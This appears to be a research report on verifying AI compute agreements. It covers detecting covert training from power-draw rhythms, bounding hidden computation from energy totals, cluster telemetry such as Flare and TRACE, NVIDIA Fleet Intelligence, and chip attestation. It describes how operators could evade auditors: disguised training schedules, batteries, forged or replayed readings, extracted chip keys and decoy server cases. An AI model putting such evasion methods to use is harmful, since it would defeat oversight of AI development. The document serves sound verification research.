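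There are 23^36 possible paths, far too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path by moving through the frames in order and keeping only the best path to each frequency. The tracker then compares V with a threshold that only 1% of simulated inference records exceed. In one example, an inference record scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

At this false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run with a steady rhythm and 96% of those whose rhythm drifted most. The fixed-frequency test detected 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The tracker still worked at two readings a second, but at one reading a second its detection rate fell to 33%.

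Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast changes before it samples. Rhythms faster than one cycle a second appear at a wrong, lower frequency through aliasing, and the tracker detects them at that frequency. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second. The building's electrical equipment can also weaken the signal. When the simulated equipment strongly suppressed power changes at 1.0 to 1.2 cycles a second, the tracker detected only 45 to 63% of runs.

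### What it costs to hide from the meter

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker detected at least 95% of the five-minute records at 43 of those settings. The most successful setting hid 55% of the records. A variant the researchers tried afterwards hid 73%.

Neither of these disguises slowed the chips, but both made the model learn less from each token. In tests on a language model with 30 million weights, the disguise that hid 55% needed 267% more training data and computing to reach the same error as ordinary training, and the one that hid 73% needed 93% more. Adjusting the training settings to suit the second disguise reduced the increase from 93% to 81%. At 93%, a run of 10^26 operations would need 1.93 × 10^26. That would deter an operator with few chips to spare, but perhaps not a government with a large cluster. The increase could also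 be quite different for a model thousands of times larger.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so an auditor can combine many weak signs. Kimpson and colleagues compare each record's score with 5,000 simulated records of permitted work. The share of permitted records that score at least as high is p, and the record contributes a factor of

e = 1 ÷ (2√p).

A record with a typical score has p = 0.5 and a factor of 0.71, while one in the top 1% has p = 0.01 and a factor of 5. The auditor multiplies the factors as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five records in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough, since 5^5 = 3,125. For an honest operator, the product tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever passes 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, provided the factors from different records are independent. Simulations of 2,000 days of permitted work produced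 three false alarms.

The test caught 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours when the disguise hid 55% of individual records. When the disguise hid 73%, the test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. In 25 of the 26 runs still undetected after a day, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would probably never have caught them.

Whether a run escaped detection depended largely on its rhythm, which stayed the same all day. Misses in different windows were therefore not independent, and adding more windows could not make up for them. The 87% is an average over rhythms the simulation picked at random, so it would overstate the chance of catching an operator who knew which rhythms the tracker missed.

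### A rhythm is not proof of training

The tracker detects a regular schedule, whatever produces it. The researchers simulated five kinds of work that train no model but have a similar cycle, including periodic inference requests, a non-AI program and the control system that regulates a chip's power. Three classifiers that used more features than the tracker each labelled at least 97% of these records as training. A better classifier would not solve the problem, because no classifier can distinguish two jobs by their power curves if the curves are the same.

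An auditor could study each building in advance and list its harmless rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. It is safer to use the list to decide how to investigate an alarm than to ignore all the rhythms on it, because ignoring them would leave gaps in which real training could go unnoticed.

Many agreements would allow fine-tuning or small training runs, which also produce rhythms in power draw. The tracker can't measure a run's size or show whether the operator declared it.

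Large batteries could remove the signal. Data centres may install energy storage to protect the grid from sudden changes in demand, and if it evens out every training step, the building's meter would record a nearly flat curve. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing another meter between the storage and the chips. A meter on the storage would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the storage is inside the server racks, the auditor's meter has to be much closer to the chips.

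### How much computation fits one energy total

An agreement may limit the amount of computation rather than its type. Every operation uses energy, so it seems natural to estimate the number of operations from the electricity bill. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this gives only a rough answer. They write the power of a chip as

P = rF + P₀,

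where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is overhead such as idle power and cooling. A meter measures P, but the auditor doesn't know r.

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them and its supply voltage. In tests on an A100, the average ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the 8-bit operations that used the least energy to 19.5 for the 32-bit operations that used the most. One thousand joules could therefore correspond to anywhere from about 50 trillion to 1,300 trillion operations. The number format accounted for most of the difference, a factor of 13.5, and the values for a factor of 1.88.

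Kimpson and colleagues calculate β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the energy total can't rule out. They express it as a fraction of everything the chip could have computed during the period in the declared number format. Their calculation rests on two assumptions:

- The meter is genuine and accurate, so the operator can't forge its readings.
- The declared computation really took place, which the auditor has to establish in some other way.

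Two limits apply to hidden work. It has to fit within the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work used, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work left free. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, β is the smaller of

[h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ ÷ F_max] ÷ r_hidden

and

(1 − h) × γ.

In the first expression, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty about the overhead, F_max is the chip's top speed in the declared format, and r_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation. In the second expression, γ is how many times faster the chip can run the hidden work's number format than the declared one.

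In the main example, the auditor has confirmed that the declared work used a 16-bit format. The A100 measurements then give a range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per declared operation and an overhead uncertainty of 41.2 watts. A hidden operation uses at least 0.51 picojoules, the figure for an 8-bit format. The chip's top speed is 312 trillion operations a second in the declared format and twice that in the 8-bit format, so γ = 2.

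Dividing 41.2 watts by 312 trillion operations a second gives 0.132 picojoules. The energy limit is therefore

(1.09h + 0.132) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14h + 0.26,

and the time limit is 2 − 2h. More declared work raises the first limit, because it gives hidden work more cover, and lowers the second, because it leaves less time. The two are equal when h is about 0.42, and β is then 1.16. A chip that was busy for 42% of its capacity with declared work could, as far as the energy total shows, have done more hidden work than it could do in the whole period in the declared format.

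This worst case combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work, and perhaps no real program achieves all three. The researchers therefore also ran pairs of jobs to see how much hidden work would pass the energy test in practice. The largest amount was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true maximum for this auditor is between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is a large amount of unexplained computation.

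### Reducing the uncertainty

More information about the declared work, or stronger assumptions about the hidden work, tightens the bound. Each row of the table includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution at an observed clock speed | 0.34 |
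| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was already warm and loaded, which narrows the overhead | 0.059 |

Re-execution, in which the auditor runs the declared work again, reduces the range of 1.09 picojoules to a small measurement error. Kimpson and colleagues assume an error of 0.05 picojoules, based on differences of 2 to 3% between A100s. They also assume that the auditor knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, because voltage changes with clock speed. Without that knowledge, β remains around 1. No method for independently observing clock speed is ready for use, so the lower rows describe what an auditor might achieve in future.

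The largest relative improvement, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful and takes at least as much energy per operation as the two measured pieces of a language model. Those pieces used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros, which uses the least energy but computes nothing useful. Excluding useless work is reasonable, but two examples don't establish the minimum energy for all useful work. An auditor who does not want to rely on those examples should use 0.34.

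An auditor concerned only about hidden training can make a weaker assumption, that the training uses a 16-bit format. The researchers consider this very likely for anyone training a leading model, because training in 8-bit integers would not produce a competitive one. This assumption alone reduces the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-execution.

As a rough guide to scale, 100,000 A100s could carry out about 9.8 × 10^26 operations in a year at top speed. If the bound for one chip applied to each of them, β = 1.16 would allow 1.1 × 10^27 hidden operations, or 11 training runs of 10^26. β = 0.059 would allow 5.8 × 10^25, a little over half of one such run. Kimpson and colleagues have not derived a bound for a whole data centre, where an operator can also choose how to divide the declared work among chips.

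The measurements come from the A100's own energy counter, which the researchers could trust because they controlled the chip. A real external meter would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply. This would increase the uncertainty about the overhead, and so increase β.

### Why the type of work is easier to establish than the amount

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and Kimpson's monitor can recognise a job without knowing how much energy each operation uses, because they rely on the shape of the power curve. Both ignore the overall strength of the signal, and their probe doesn't register steady current. If each operation in a training run used twice as much energy, the curve would be higher but could still rise and fall once a second. Compute accounting depends on total energy, the area under the curve, so an unknown energy per operation affects the estimate directly.

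Longer observation gives a classifier more chances to detect a pattern, at least if its errors vary from window to window. It also averages out the meter's random noise, but a longer energy record still doesn't show whether the operator ran a few energy-intensive operations or many that each used little energy.

An auditor can avoid part of this problem by using a classifier to measure time instead of energy. Suppose the auditor finds from random windows, with 95% confidence, that undeclared work took up at most 0.1% of a cluster's chip-time. Even at the faster 8-bit speed, the hidden work could then be at most 0.2% of the cluster's capacity in the declared format. This bound is about 30 times tighter than β = 0.059 and doesn't depend on knowing the energy per operation. The auditor does need a clean reference recording, a test that reliably recognises undeclared work, and a probe on each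 sampled chip, because a meter at the building's input can't show what any single chip was doing.

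## What working clusters already record

Cluster owners already collect a great deal of telemetry to find faults, bill customers and plan capacity. A current probe on every sampled chip, however, would be new equipment for any data centre.

### Readings, network data and job records

On NVIDIA clusters, chip readings usually come from DCGM, which collects them from all the GPUs in a server. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes DCGM as a local diagnostic tool with no central display. A companion program, DCGM Exporter, passes the readings to the owner's monitoring system. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability*, a reference design for AI data centres, combines the readings with system logs, application measurements and network health data. Timestamps and identifiers link these records to one another and to the customer who was using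 the machine.

The design keeps data for one to two weeks in fast databases and for months to years in cheaper storage. An auditor investigating a run a month after it ended would depend on the long-term copy. A central gateway also filters and samples the data before storing it, so the auditor needs to know its settings. Nine basic readings a second from each of 100,000 chips add up to about 230 terabytes (TB) a year. Storing that much is affordable, so an agreement could require the operator to keep all of it.

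The job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, records whose job was running, which chip readings don't show. *OmniPilot* (2026) is a system that advises users on how to run language models on a mixed GPU cluster. It collects the records of all users' jobs from Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, and about 92% of those jobs also have a summary of how they used the hardware. An auditor would have to ask about the other 8%. Those jobs may have failed within seconds, but a single long one could have used more computing than thousands of short ones.

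To protect privacy, *OmniPilot* replaces each user's name with a salted hash, a code computed from the name and an extra value. An auditor could see from the codes that the same user ran 50 jobs, but would need the cluster owner's help to identify them. This may be reasonable for an audit, since the auditor needs a name only after finding something suspicious.

A cloud company can see many attributes of a customer's work without opening the customer's files. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists these attributes and their possible uses. The table summarises the attributes most relevant to telemetry.

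| What the cloud company can observe | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Power over time | Whether the work was training or inference |
| Traffic between servers | Class and amount of work, since large training runs need fast links |
| Traffic between chips within a server | Class and amount of work |
| Use of processing cores and memory bandwidth | Class and amount of work, since core use tends to be steady in training and variable in inference |
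| Number format | Whether the work was AI, which often uses lower precision than scientific computing |
| Changes to the weights in memory | Whether the work was training |
| Training data | Class and amount of work, and a detailed check of what the customer trained |

According to the study, it would be unusual for a cloud company to collect some of the more detailed telemetry on an individual customer. The claim about steady core use also depends on how often the company takes readings, since more frequent readings may show the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues used to detect a large run.

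Training programs also keep logs, which usually record each step's duration and the model's current error. In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, a talk about a tool called TrainCheck, Jiang argues that such periodic signals are too coarse and noisy to catch many faults. TrainCheck runs inside the training program and tests rules that correct training should satisfy, for example that an optimizer step changes the weights. An auditor could use a record of that test as direct evidence of training, which power readings can't provide. But the operator would have to run the tool, so it is better suited to confirming a declared run than to finding a hidden one.

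### A tracer on 6,000 chips

*Flare* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of continuous tracing in a large working cluster. It describes the Flare system, which the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group has run for over eight months on more than 6,000 GPUs to find out why training jobs fail or run slowly.

Ant's engineers could not leave PyTorch's profiler on all the time. For a language model with 70 billion weights on 512 H800 GPUs (a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China), it wrote 5.5 gigabytes of logs per training step. Flare records only selected events. On the GPU, these are mainly matrix multiplications and data exchanges between chips, which take up most of the time in language-model training. On the host, Flare records a few operations that often delay a run, such as loading data or waiting for the GPU to finish. It stores each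 event's start and end times, along with the dimensions and memory layout of the data that the GPU kernels process.

A separate thread gathers the timings in the background, so the training program hardly slows down. In tests on up to 1,024 H800s, the slowdown averaged 0.43% for large language and vision models and 1.02% for a small recommendation model. In another test on 16 A100s, Flare wrote at most 0.78 megabytes per GPU per step, less than half a percent of what the full profiler wrote. At that rate, with ten-second steps, 100,000 chips would produce about 670 TB a day, around a thousand times as much as the nine basic readings. An operator might therefore keep the full logs for a few days and a random sample of them for longer.

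### What Flare's logs would show an auditor

Flare's logs would be strong evidence of the class of work a cluster was running, because they record when a training program loads data, multiplies matrices and exchanges results between chips at each step.

They would also help with compute accounting, because the dimensions of a matrix multiplication determine how many operations it takes. In one of Ant's models, which had 80 billion weights, a layer used a weight matrix of 8,192 by 33,936. Passing 4,096 tokens through it takes

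2 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 33,936 ≈ 2.3 trillion operations.

An auditor could estimate the total well by adding up all the recorded multiplications. Unlike an estimate from power readings, this estimate would not depend on the energy used per operation.

An auditor can also compare the dimensions with the operator's declaration. When Ant's engineers moved the same model to different training software, Flare recorded matrices of 8,192 by 8,484, because each of four chips now held a quarter of the original matrix. The operation ran 65.3% slower because that width suited the chips' arithmetic units badly, and the engineers fixed this by padding it to 8,512. An auditor could use such a record to calculate the full layer's width and check whether the declared model has a layer of that size.

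Flare does not record every kernel, but it measures how much time the unrecorded ones take. If T_step is the length of a training step, T_inter the time between steps that goes to work on the host, and T_minority the time that unrecorded kernels occupy the GPU, then

V_minority = T_minority ÷ (T_step − T_inter).

In a well-tuned job, 9% of the time was unexplained. This share rose to 28% when engineers changed three minor parts of the model without optimising the code for them. An auditor could treat the share as an upper limit on how much unrecorded work the chip did during a step, but the limit is loose because some time is unexplained even in a well-tuned job, and harmless changes can triple the share.

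The biggest gap is that Flare covers only the training processes it attaches to. A job that ran without it would leave no Flare log, and services that only answer users' requests are outside its purpose. Ant's own teams also choose which events Flare records. Any team can add Python functions before it starts a job, while the infrastructure team registers C++ functions. An auditor would therefore need to compare the logs with scheduler records and power readings. If a chip drew high power for ten hours and neither a Flare log nor a declared inference job covered that time, the operator would need to explain what the chip was doing.

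When Flare is attached to a job and the program on one chip sends no data for a set time, Flare treats the job as stalled. It then attaches a debugger to the stalled processes and reads the registers that show how far each data transfer got. In tests on up to 16 A100s, this found the faulty chip in at most 309 seconds. Engineers had previously needed more than half an hour at the scale of a thousand GPUs. A similar rule for audits could require the operator to account for missing records when they occur, instead of leaving the auditor to discover the gaps months later.

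### Finding departures from normal

Like Kimpson's monitor of declared work, part of Flare's diagnosis compares a job with recordings of healthy ones. A main signal is issue latency, the time between the host sending a kernel to the GPU and the GPU starting it. In a healthy job, the host works well ahead and kernels wait in a queue. When something delays the host, the queue empties and the next kernels start almost as soon as the host sends them, so very short latencies suggest a problem.

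Flare compares the whole distribution of latencies with healthy distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values in one distribution have to move to match the other. It raises a warning if this distance is larger than the greatest distance between any two healthy distributions. In one case, a developer had left a timer running on a job that used 256 GPUs. The problem was visible in the latencies but not clearly visible in the overall training speed. Switching off the timer made the job 2.66% more efficient.

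Cui and colleagues compared Flare's results with human diagnoses for 113 jobs from one week. Flare correctly identified nine lasting slowdowns and wrongly reported two others. The paper gives a false-alarm rate of 1.9% and an accuracy of 81.8%, but this accuracy is the share of warnings that were correct (nine of eleven) and does not show how many slowdowns Flare missed. One false warning came from a model trained on images of different sizes, and the other came from a recommendation model that kept part of its data on the host. These errors stopped after the engineers adjusted the thresholds for both types of job.

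Cui and colleagues say that Flare can't detect slowdowns after a major change in a model's design until it has collected new reference data. They calibrate it separately for each training framework and cluster size. An auditor who used the same method could expect similar trouble with new kinds of honest work.

Faults are also common. Over three months, Ant's cluster had 127 errors and 135 slowdowns across 3,047 jobs, or about three faults a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 a day. An auditor who investigated every unusual record would spend most of their time on broken cables and badly written code, so it makes sense to use the operator's fault reports to explain as many of these records as possible, and to check a random sample of those explanations.

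### Averages that hide the work

Most clusters have nothing as detailed as Flare and rely on readings taken at fixed times, which can miss a slowdown. *Step-Aligned Telemetry for PyTorch Distributed Training* (Srivastav, 2026) gives the example of a display that shows 94% GPU utilisation and almost full memory while training runs at half its normal speed. Utilisation usually means the share of time the chip was running any kernel, including one waiting for data from another chip.

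Readings taken every few seconds also mix the phases of training. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts for 0.7 seconds while it computes and 490 watts for 0.3 seconds while it communicates. The average over each one-second step is

0.7 × 700 + 0.3 × 490 = 637 watts.

A monitor that stores five-second averages will record 637 watts every time. An inference job drawing a constant 637 watts would produce the same record. Averages are enough to show that the chip was busy and how much energy it used, but an auditor who wants to identify training by the rhythm of its power draw needs the faster readings taken before averaging.

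Averaging across chips can hide activity on a few of them. If ten chips in a group of 1,000 switch from idling at 100 watts to training at 700, the group's average rises by only six watts. An owner watching the overall power bill can ignore this, but an auditor may be looking for those ten chips. Srivastav recommends recording one complete step at a time and comparing the slowest chip with the median. This would also suit an audit of a declared run, but not an undeclared one, because the method requires knowing where each step begins and ends.

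Averages also depend on the period they cover. *OmniPilot* originally had trouble with out-of-date readings in its averages, and now averages DCGM data only between the recorded start and end of serving. If a job spends ten minutes loading a model at 5% utilisation and ten minutes serving users at 65%, the average for the whole job is 35%, a level at which the chip never ran. An auditor who receives only job averages should at least ask for the exact start and end times used to calculate them.

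If a power sensor measures only part of the time, its readings can be wrong before anyone averages them. For example, a sensor might measure for 25 milliseconds in every 100 and report the result as the power for the whole period. If a program alternates between drawing 700 watts for 25 milliseconds and 300 watts for 75, its true average is 400 watts. The sensor could report anything from 300 to 700 watts, depending on how its measurements line up with the program, and collecting readings more often would not correct the error.

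For most jobs, the timing of the program and the sensor drifts relative to each other, and the errors largely cancel out. A one-second training step spans ten of the sensor's measurements, so its rhythm remains visible. The risk is greatest for energy totals of programs with short, regular cycles. A simple check, suggested by the smart plug in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, is to compare the chip's own readings with an external meter on a few servers while they run typical work. The close agreement between chip and plug on ordinary jobs is reassuring, but an average across many jobs can hide a large error on one of them.

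### TRACE and the auditor's question

Engineers designed these records for their own use. The TRACE study (Telemetry Rules for Accelerator-Cluster Evidence) examines what an auditor can detect, rule out and attribute from data-centre telemetry when the concern is a large training run on a monitored cluster. The *TRACE artifact* contains the project's code, rules and computed results.

TRACE defines 15 observables, or things an auditor could learn from telemetry, and specifies which values count as evidence for each. A program applies written rules to these values. Another part of the project uses a graded model, in which pieces of evidence support a conclusion to different degrees. An auditor and an operator could agree on rules like these before an inspection, and anyone could later check that the auditor applied them correctly.

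To test the rules, the project generated 20,284 artificial cases from 24 families of scenario. The project chose how many cases of each kind to include, so the counts don't show how common violations are. The correct answers come from the same constants that the rules use. For example, if a rule raises a warning above 1,000 chips, the answer key marks every case above 1,000 chips as a warning. A perfect match therefore shows that the program follows its rules, but not that 1,000 chips is a sensible limit or that real training would exceed it. The *TRACE artifact* describes the match rate as a measure of internal consistency, not of detection. Its rates of successful evasion likewise describe how the rules respond to constructed inputs.

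Such tests can still expose contradictions between rules and show how a small change in a threshold alters the results. The project keeps six earlier rounds of tests so that others can trace changes in the reported numbers. But detection and false-alarm rates have to be measured on real machines.

TRACE includes two real cases. In one, the project ran known jobs on a cluster in 19 scheduled time windows while a read-only program recorded the telemetry. The project kept a separate record of what was running in each window. Nineteen windows can show which readings respond to which kind of work, but they are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. Even if the rules had judged all 19 correctly and the windows were independent, the true error rate could be as high as about 15%.

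The other case uses a cloud provider's account records, which list the resources that customers rented. An auditor can set a simple upper limit on an account's computing by multiplying the rented chip-time by the highest speed the chip could reach. Suppose an account rented 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or 3.6 billion chip-seconds. At a very generous 4 × 10^15 operations a second, the total is at most 1.4 × 10^25. This rules out a run of 10^26 operations on that account, but not one of 10^25, however well the customer's programs performed. A more realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 would give a tenth of the total, but would be unsafe as an upper limit.

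TRACE assumes high chip speeds for this reason. Several are the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers with zero-skipping turned on, which ordinary training doesn't reach. The *TRACE artifact* says these speeds are the project's own assumptions, not tied to particular versions of the manufacturers' data sheets, and that none of its conclusions about ruling out a run depends on them.

The raw data from both cases remain private. The cluster's operator agreed to the study but not to publishing the data. The provider's records could identify a customer through the combination of rare hardware, times and costs, even after the project removed the names. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the original analysis, though they can inspect the analysis programs and run them on new data. The same problem would arise in a real audit, because the details that make a record useful for attribution also make it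 sensitive.

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA runs a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, whose records the US government could use in audits. The company made it generally available in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent sends telemetry to a cloud service managed by NVIDIA, where the customer can see its chips across all its data centres. NVIDIA publishes the agent's code so that customers can check what it does. Jacobs reports that the software can't switch off a chip or change how it behaves.

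The agent builds on DCGM and monitors power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, the links between chips, and hardware errors. It also checks whether servers run the same drivers and firmware (the software built into the hardware). Converge Digest reports that the service uses attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, to confirm that a GPU runs approved firmware in an unaltered configuration. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the agent works on three generations of NVIDIA chips, but attestation is available only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

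The system can also estimate where a chip is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a method based on telemetry and network delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip replies to a server within ten milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

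NVIDIA first offered the software as an option. Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, because an operator could decline to install it. Tom's Hardware, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that NVIDIA now requires computing companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they want to become NVIDIA Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. The report relied on people familiar with the requirement, and NVIDIA had not clarified whether existing partners must enrol too.

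On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it was expanding its export-control programme. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the company will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose is to verify "the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls.

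NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a large deployment for an audit tool, but a single large cluster can contain as many chips, and the figure doesn't show what share of the chips at risk of smuggling the service covers. TecnoAndroid notes that NVIDIA gave no timetable for the requirement and didn't explain exactly how an audit would check location. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the company has not disclosed penalties for customers who don't comply.

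NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which is still useful because software reports only on machines where someone has installed it. Inspections can also miss diverted servers. Tom's Hardware reports that US prosecutors accused people associated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The alleged scheme used empty server cases for inspections while the real machines went elsewhere. A regular signed reply from each chip would make such a scheme harder, as long as someone follows up when a chip stops replying.

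Fleet Intelligence therefore addresses the first of an auditor's questions, whether each chip is present and genuine. Its utilisation readings also show whether each chip was busy. NVIDIA's descriptions of the service and of the new requirement include no check of what kind of work a chip did, how much it did, or whether the work matched a declaration. Firmware attestation doesn't provide these checks, because a chip with approved firmware can still run a forbidden training job.

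The agent collects several of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses. NVIDIA or a regulator with access to the data could in principle add workload classification without new hardware. They would first have to show that the readings are frequent enough and that the classifier works on large commercial clusters. Customers might also object, since they accepted the agent as a way to look after their machines and prove where the machines are.

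A chip's location is also weak evidence of who benefits from it. A company in a restricted country can rent computing power from a chip that never leaves its approved building. New US rules on remote access address this problem, and NVIDIA says it is implementing them worldwide.

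## Whether a record is genuine, and who may see it

Most records working clusters keep pass through software the operator controls. An external meter avoids that software but can't read the chip's counters. An auditor who wants evidence from inside the chip therefore needs some assurance that nobody altered it on the way out. The operator also has legitimate secrets in these records, such as the design of an unreleased model, and will want to limit who sees them.

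### From the sensor to the auditor

Suppose a chip draws 640 watts at 14:03. A sensor measures the power, and the chip's firmware converts the measurement into a number. The driver, a program on the host, reads this number and passes it to monitoring software such as DCGM, which sends it to a database. The auditor gets a copy from the database. An operator with full control of the host could change 640 to 300 at several points along this route, so the auditor needs a different assurance at each stage.

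| Stage | What the auditor needs | What the operator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Between the sensor and the firmware | A protected read path, which the operator's software can't write to | Feed the firmware a false value |
| In the firmware | A signature made with a key that never leaves the chip | Change the value on the host |
| In the signed message | A random number that the auditor has just sent | Send a genuine reading from last week |
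| In the monitoring software | Proof of which program is running | Drop readings, or average away the important ones |

The chip has to sign the reading before it reaches the host. If software on the host adds the signature, the operator can change the number first, and the signature will cover the false value.

A random number, called a nonce, prevents the operator from replaying old but genuine readings. The auditor picks the nonce, sends it to the chip and checks that it appears in the signed message. The operator could not have known the nonce in advance, so the message must be new. For a continuous record, the auditor could send a new nonce every hour, and the chip could number its readings within the hour. A deleted reading would then leave a gap in the numbers.

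Even a perfect chain of this kind only prevents forgery. A chip running disguised training will sign its real power readings, and the auditor still has to recognise the training from those readings.

### Secure boot and attestation

Current chips supply part of this chain. Secure boot controls which firmware a chip can run, and attestation shows an outsider which firmware it is running. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes both.

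When an H100 starts, a fixed part of its hardware, the root of trust, checks the signature on the firmware. The chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents anyone from changing that firmware until the next reset. Earlier chips had some of this protection. The V100 authenticated its firmware, and the A100's generation added a separate microcontroller that checks whether NVIDIA has revoked the firmware.

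Attestation depends on a private key that NVIDIA burns into fuses in each H100 during manufacture. NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. A check then works as follows:

1. The party that wants proof generates a nonce of at least 128 bits and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip puts the nonce into a report with measurements, which are fingerprints of its firmware and other components. It signs the report with an attestation key, which it generates at each full reset. The key in the fuses signs a certificate for the attestation key.
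3. NVIDIA's attestation service follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, makes sure that none has been revoked, and checks the signature on the report.
4. The service fetches the correct measurements for that GPU model and driver version, against which it can judge the report.

The service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request that uses it for the same chip. Only the server that handled the first request stores the nonce, so an auditor should generate its own nonce and check that the report contains it.

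Researchers disagree about whether an H100 can also sign its telemetry. McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) write in *Penrose* that it can sign its performance counters, so anyone could verify that a legitimate GPU produced them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 has no sealed logging, and that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Nertney's account fits the second view better, because the signed report contains measurements of hardware and software components, and the chip disables its performance counters in the protected mode that Nertney's account covers.

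H100s therefore give an auditor verified firmware, a unique key in each chip and fresh challenges for attestation reports, but no protected read path and no signature for ordinary readings. Only NVIDIA could add these to existing chips through new firmware, because secure boot rejects firmware from anyone else. A rival state would have to trust NVIDIA. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of the system, notes that NVIDIA has published some components, but most remain inside the chip or come only as compiled programs.

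Nertney also says that the H100 is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap for an audit, because an operator that owns the building can work on its chips undisturbed for months. Monfared and colleagues cite *TEE.fail* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025), which showed that an attacker can break confidential computing cheaply by intercepting signals on a server's memory bus.

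An operator that extracted a chip's key could sign any reading in that chip's name. But every H100 has its own key, and a run of 10^26 operations would use 7.9% of the yearly capacity of 100,000 chips, so the operator would need around 7,900 keys to forge all the run's records. This would take a lot of work if each key required a separate physical attack, though a flaw in the shared firmware could make it much easier.

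### Confidential computing turns off the counters

Confidential computing lets a customer use a rented chip without revealing programs or data to the machine's owner. The H100 encrypts whatever passes between it and the customer's virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the owner can't inspect. Servers have a small management controller that normally reports temperatures and performance counters to technicians. According to Nertney, the H100 limits this controller to anonymous "card health" information.

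These protections remove much of the data an auditor would want to read. ACM Queue reports that the hardware disables all of the GPU's performance counters in this mode. NVIDIA says this is to prevent side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as memory traffic. In its guide to running protected systems, NVIDIA (2025) adds that firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems.

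A separate mode for developers, CC-DevTools, keeps the encryption but makes the counters available again. It would be of little use in an audit. According to NVIDIA's release notes for the H100's generation, a chip started in this mode fails attestation, so an auditor can't have both counters and a passing attestation. Changing the mode also requires a reset, so the operator always knows when the counters are on, and the auditor can't sample them at an unexpected moment during a run. Nsight Compute may not work even in this mode, since NVIDIA's *Known Issues* page for that profiler excludes profiling in any confidential-computing mode.

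Methods that need detailed counters, such as *Wave*'s check of a model's size, don't work on protected workloads. The auditor would have to rely on external meters, network traffic and the scheduler's records instead. An agreement could require operators to turn off the protection during inspections, but customers who chose it to keep their data secret would probably object, and an operator with advance warning could change what the chip was running.

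The problem is likely to grow as more companies protect their models this way. One version of the feature allows only one GPU per protected virtual machine, but NVIDIA has also released a version for servers with eight H100s.

### Chips designed for verification

Baker and colleagues propose using a chip's security features to produce evidence for an auditor. A hardware-backed workload certificate would be a statement, signed by the chip, of the work it did. Secure boot would ensure that the chip ran trusted system software. This software would have access to the kernels and the contents of memory, so it could identify the program, model and data, and the chip would sign the result. A certificate could state, for example, that a chip ran only the declared inference program with the declared weights during March, without including the weights themselves.

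Baker and colleagues think features built into the chip could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method they consider. Secure boot and confidential computing are already common in some form, but researchers still need a protocol that identifies the program and locates the model and data even when the operator tries to obscure them. They also need a way to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design, because a state may not trust a chip from a rival's factory. Chip companies would then have to adopt the new designs, and operators might have to replace older chips. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around such mechanisms until this work has made substantial progress.

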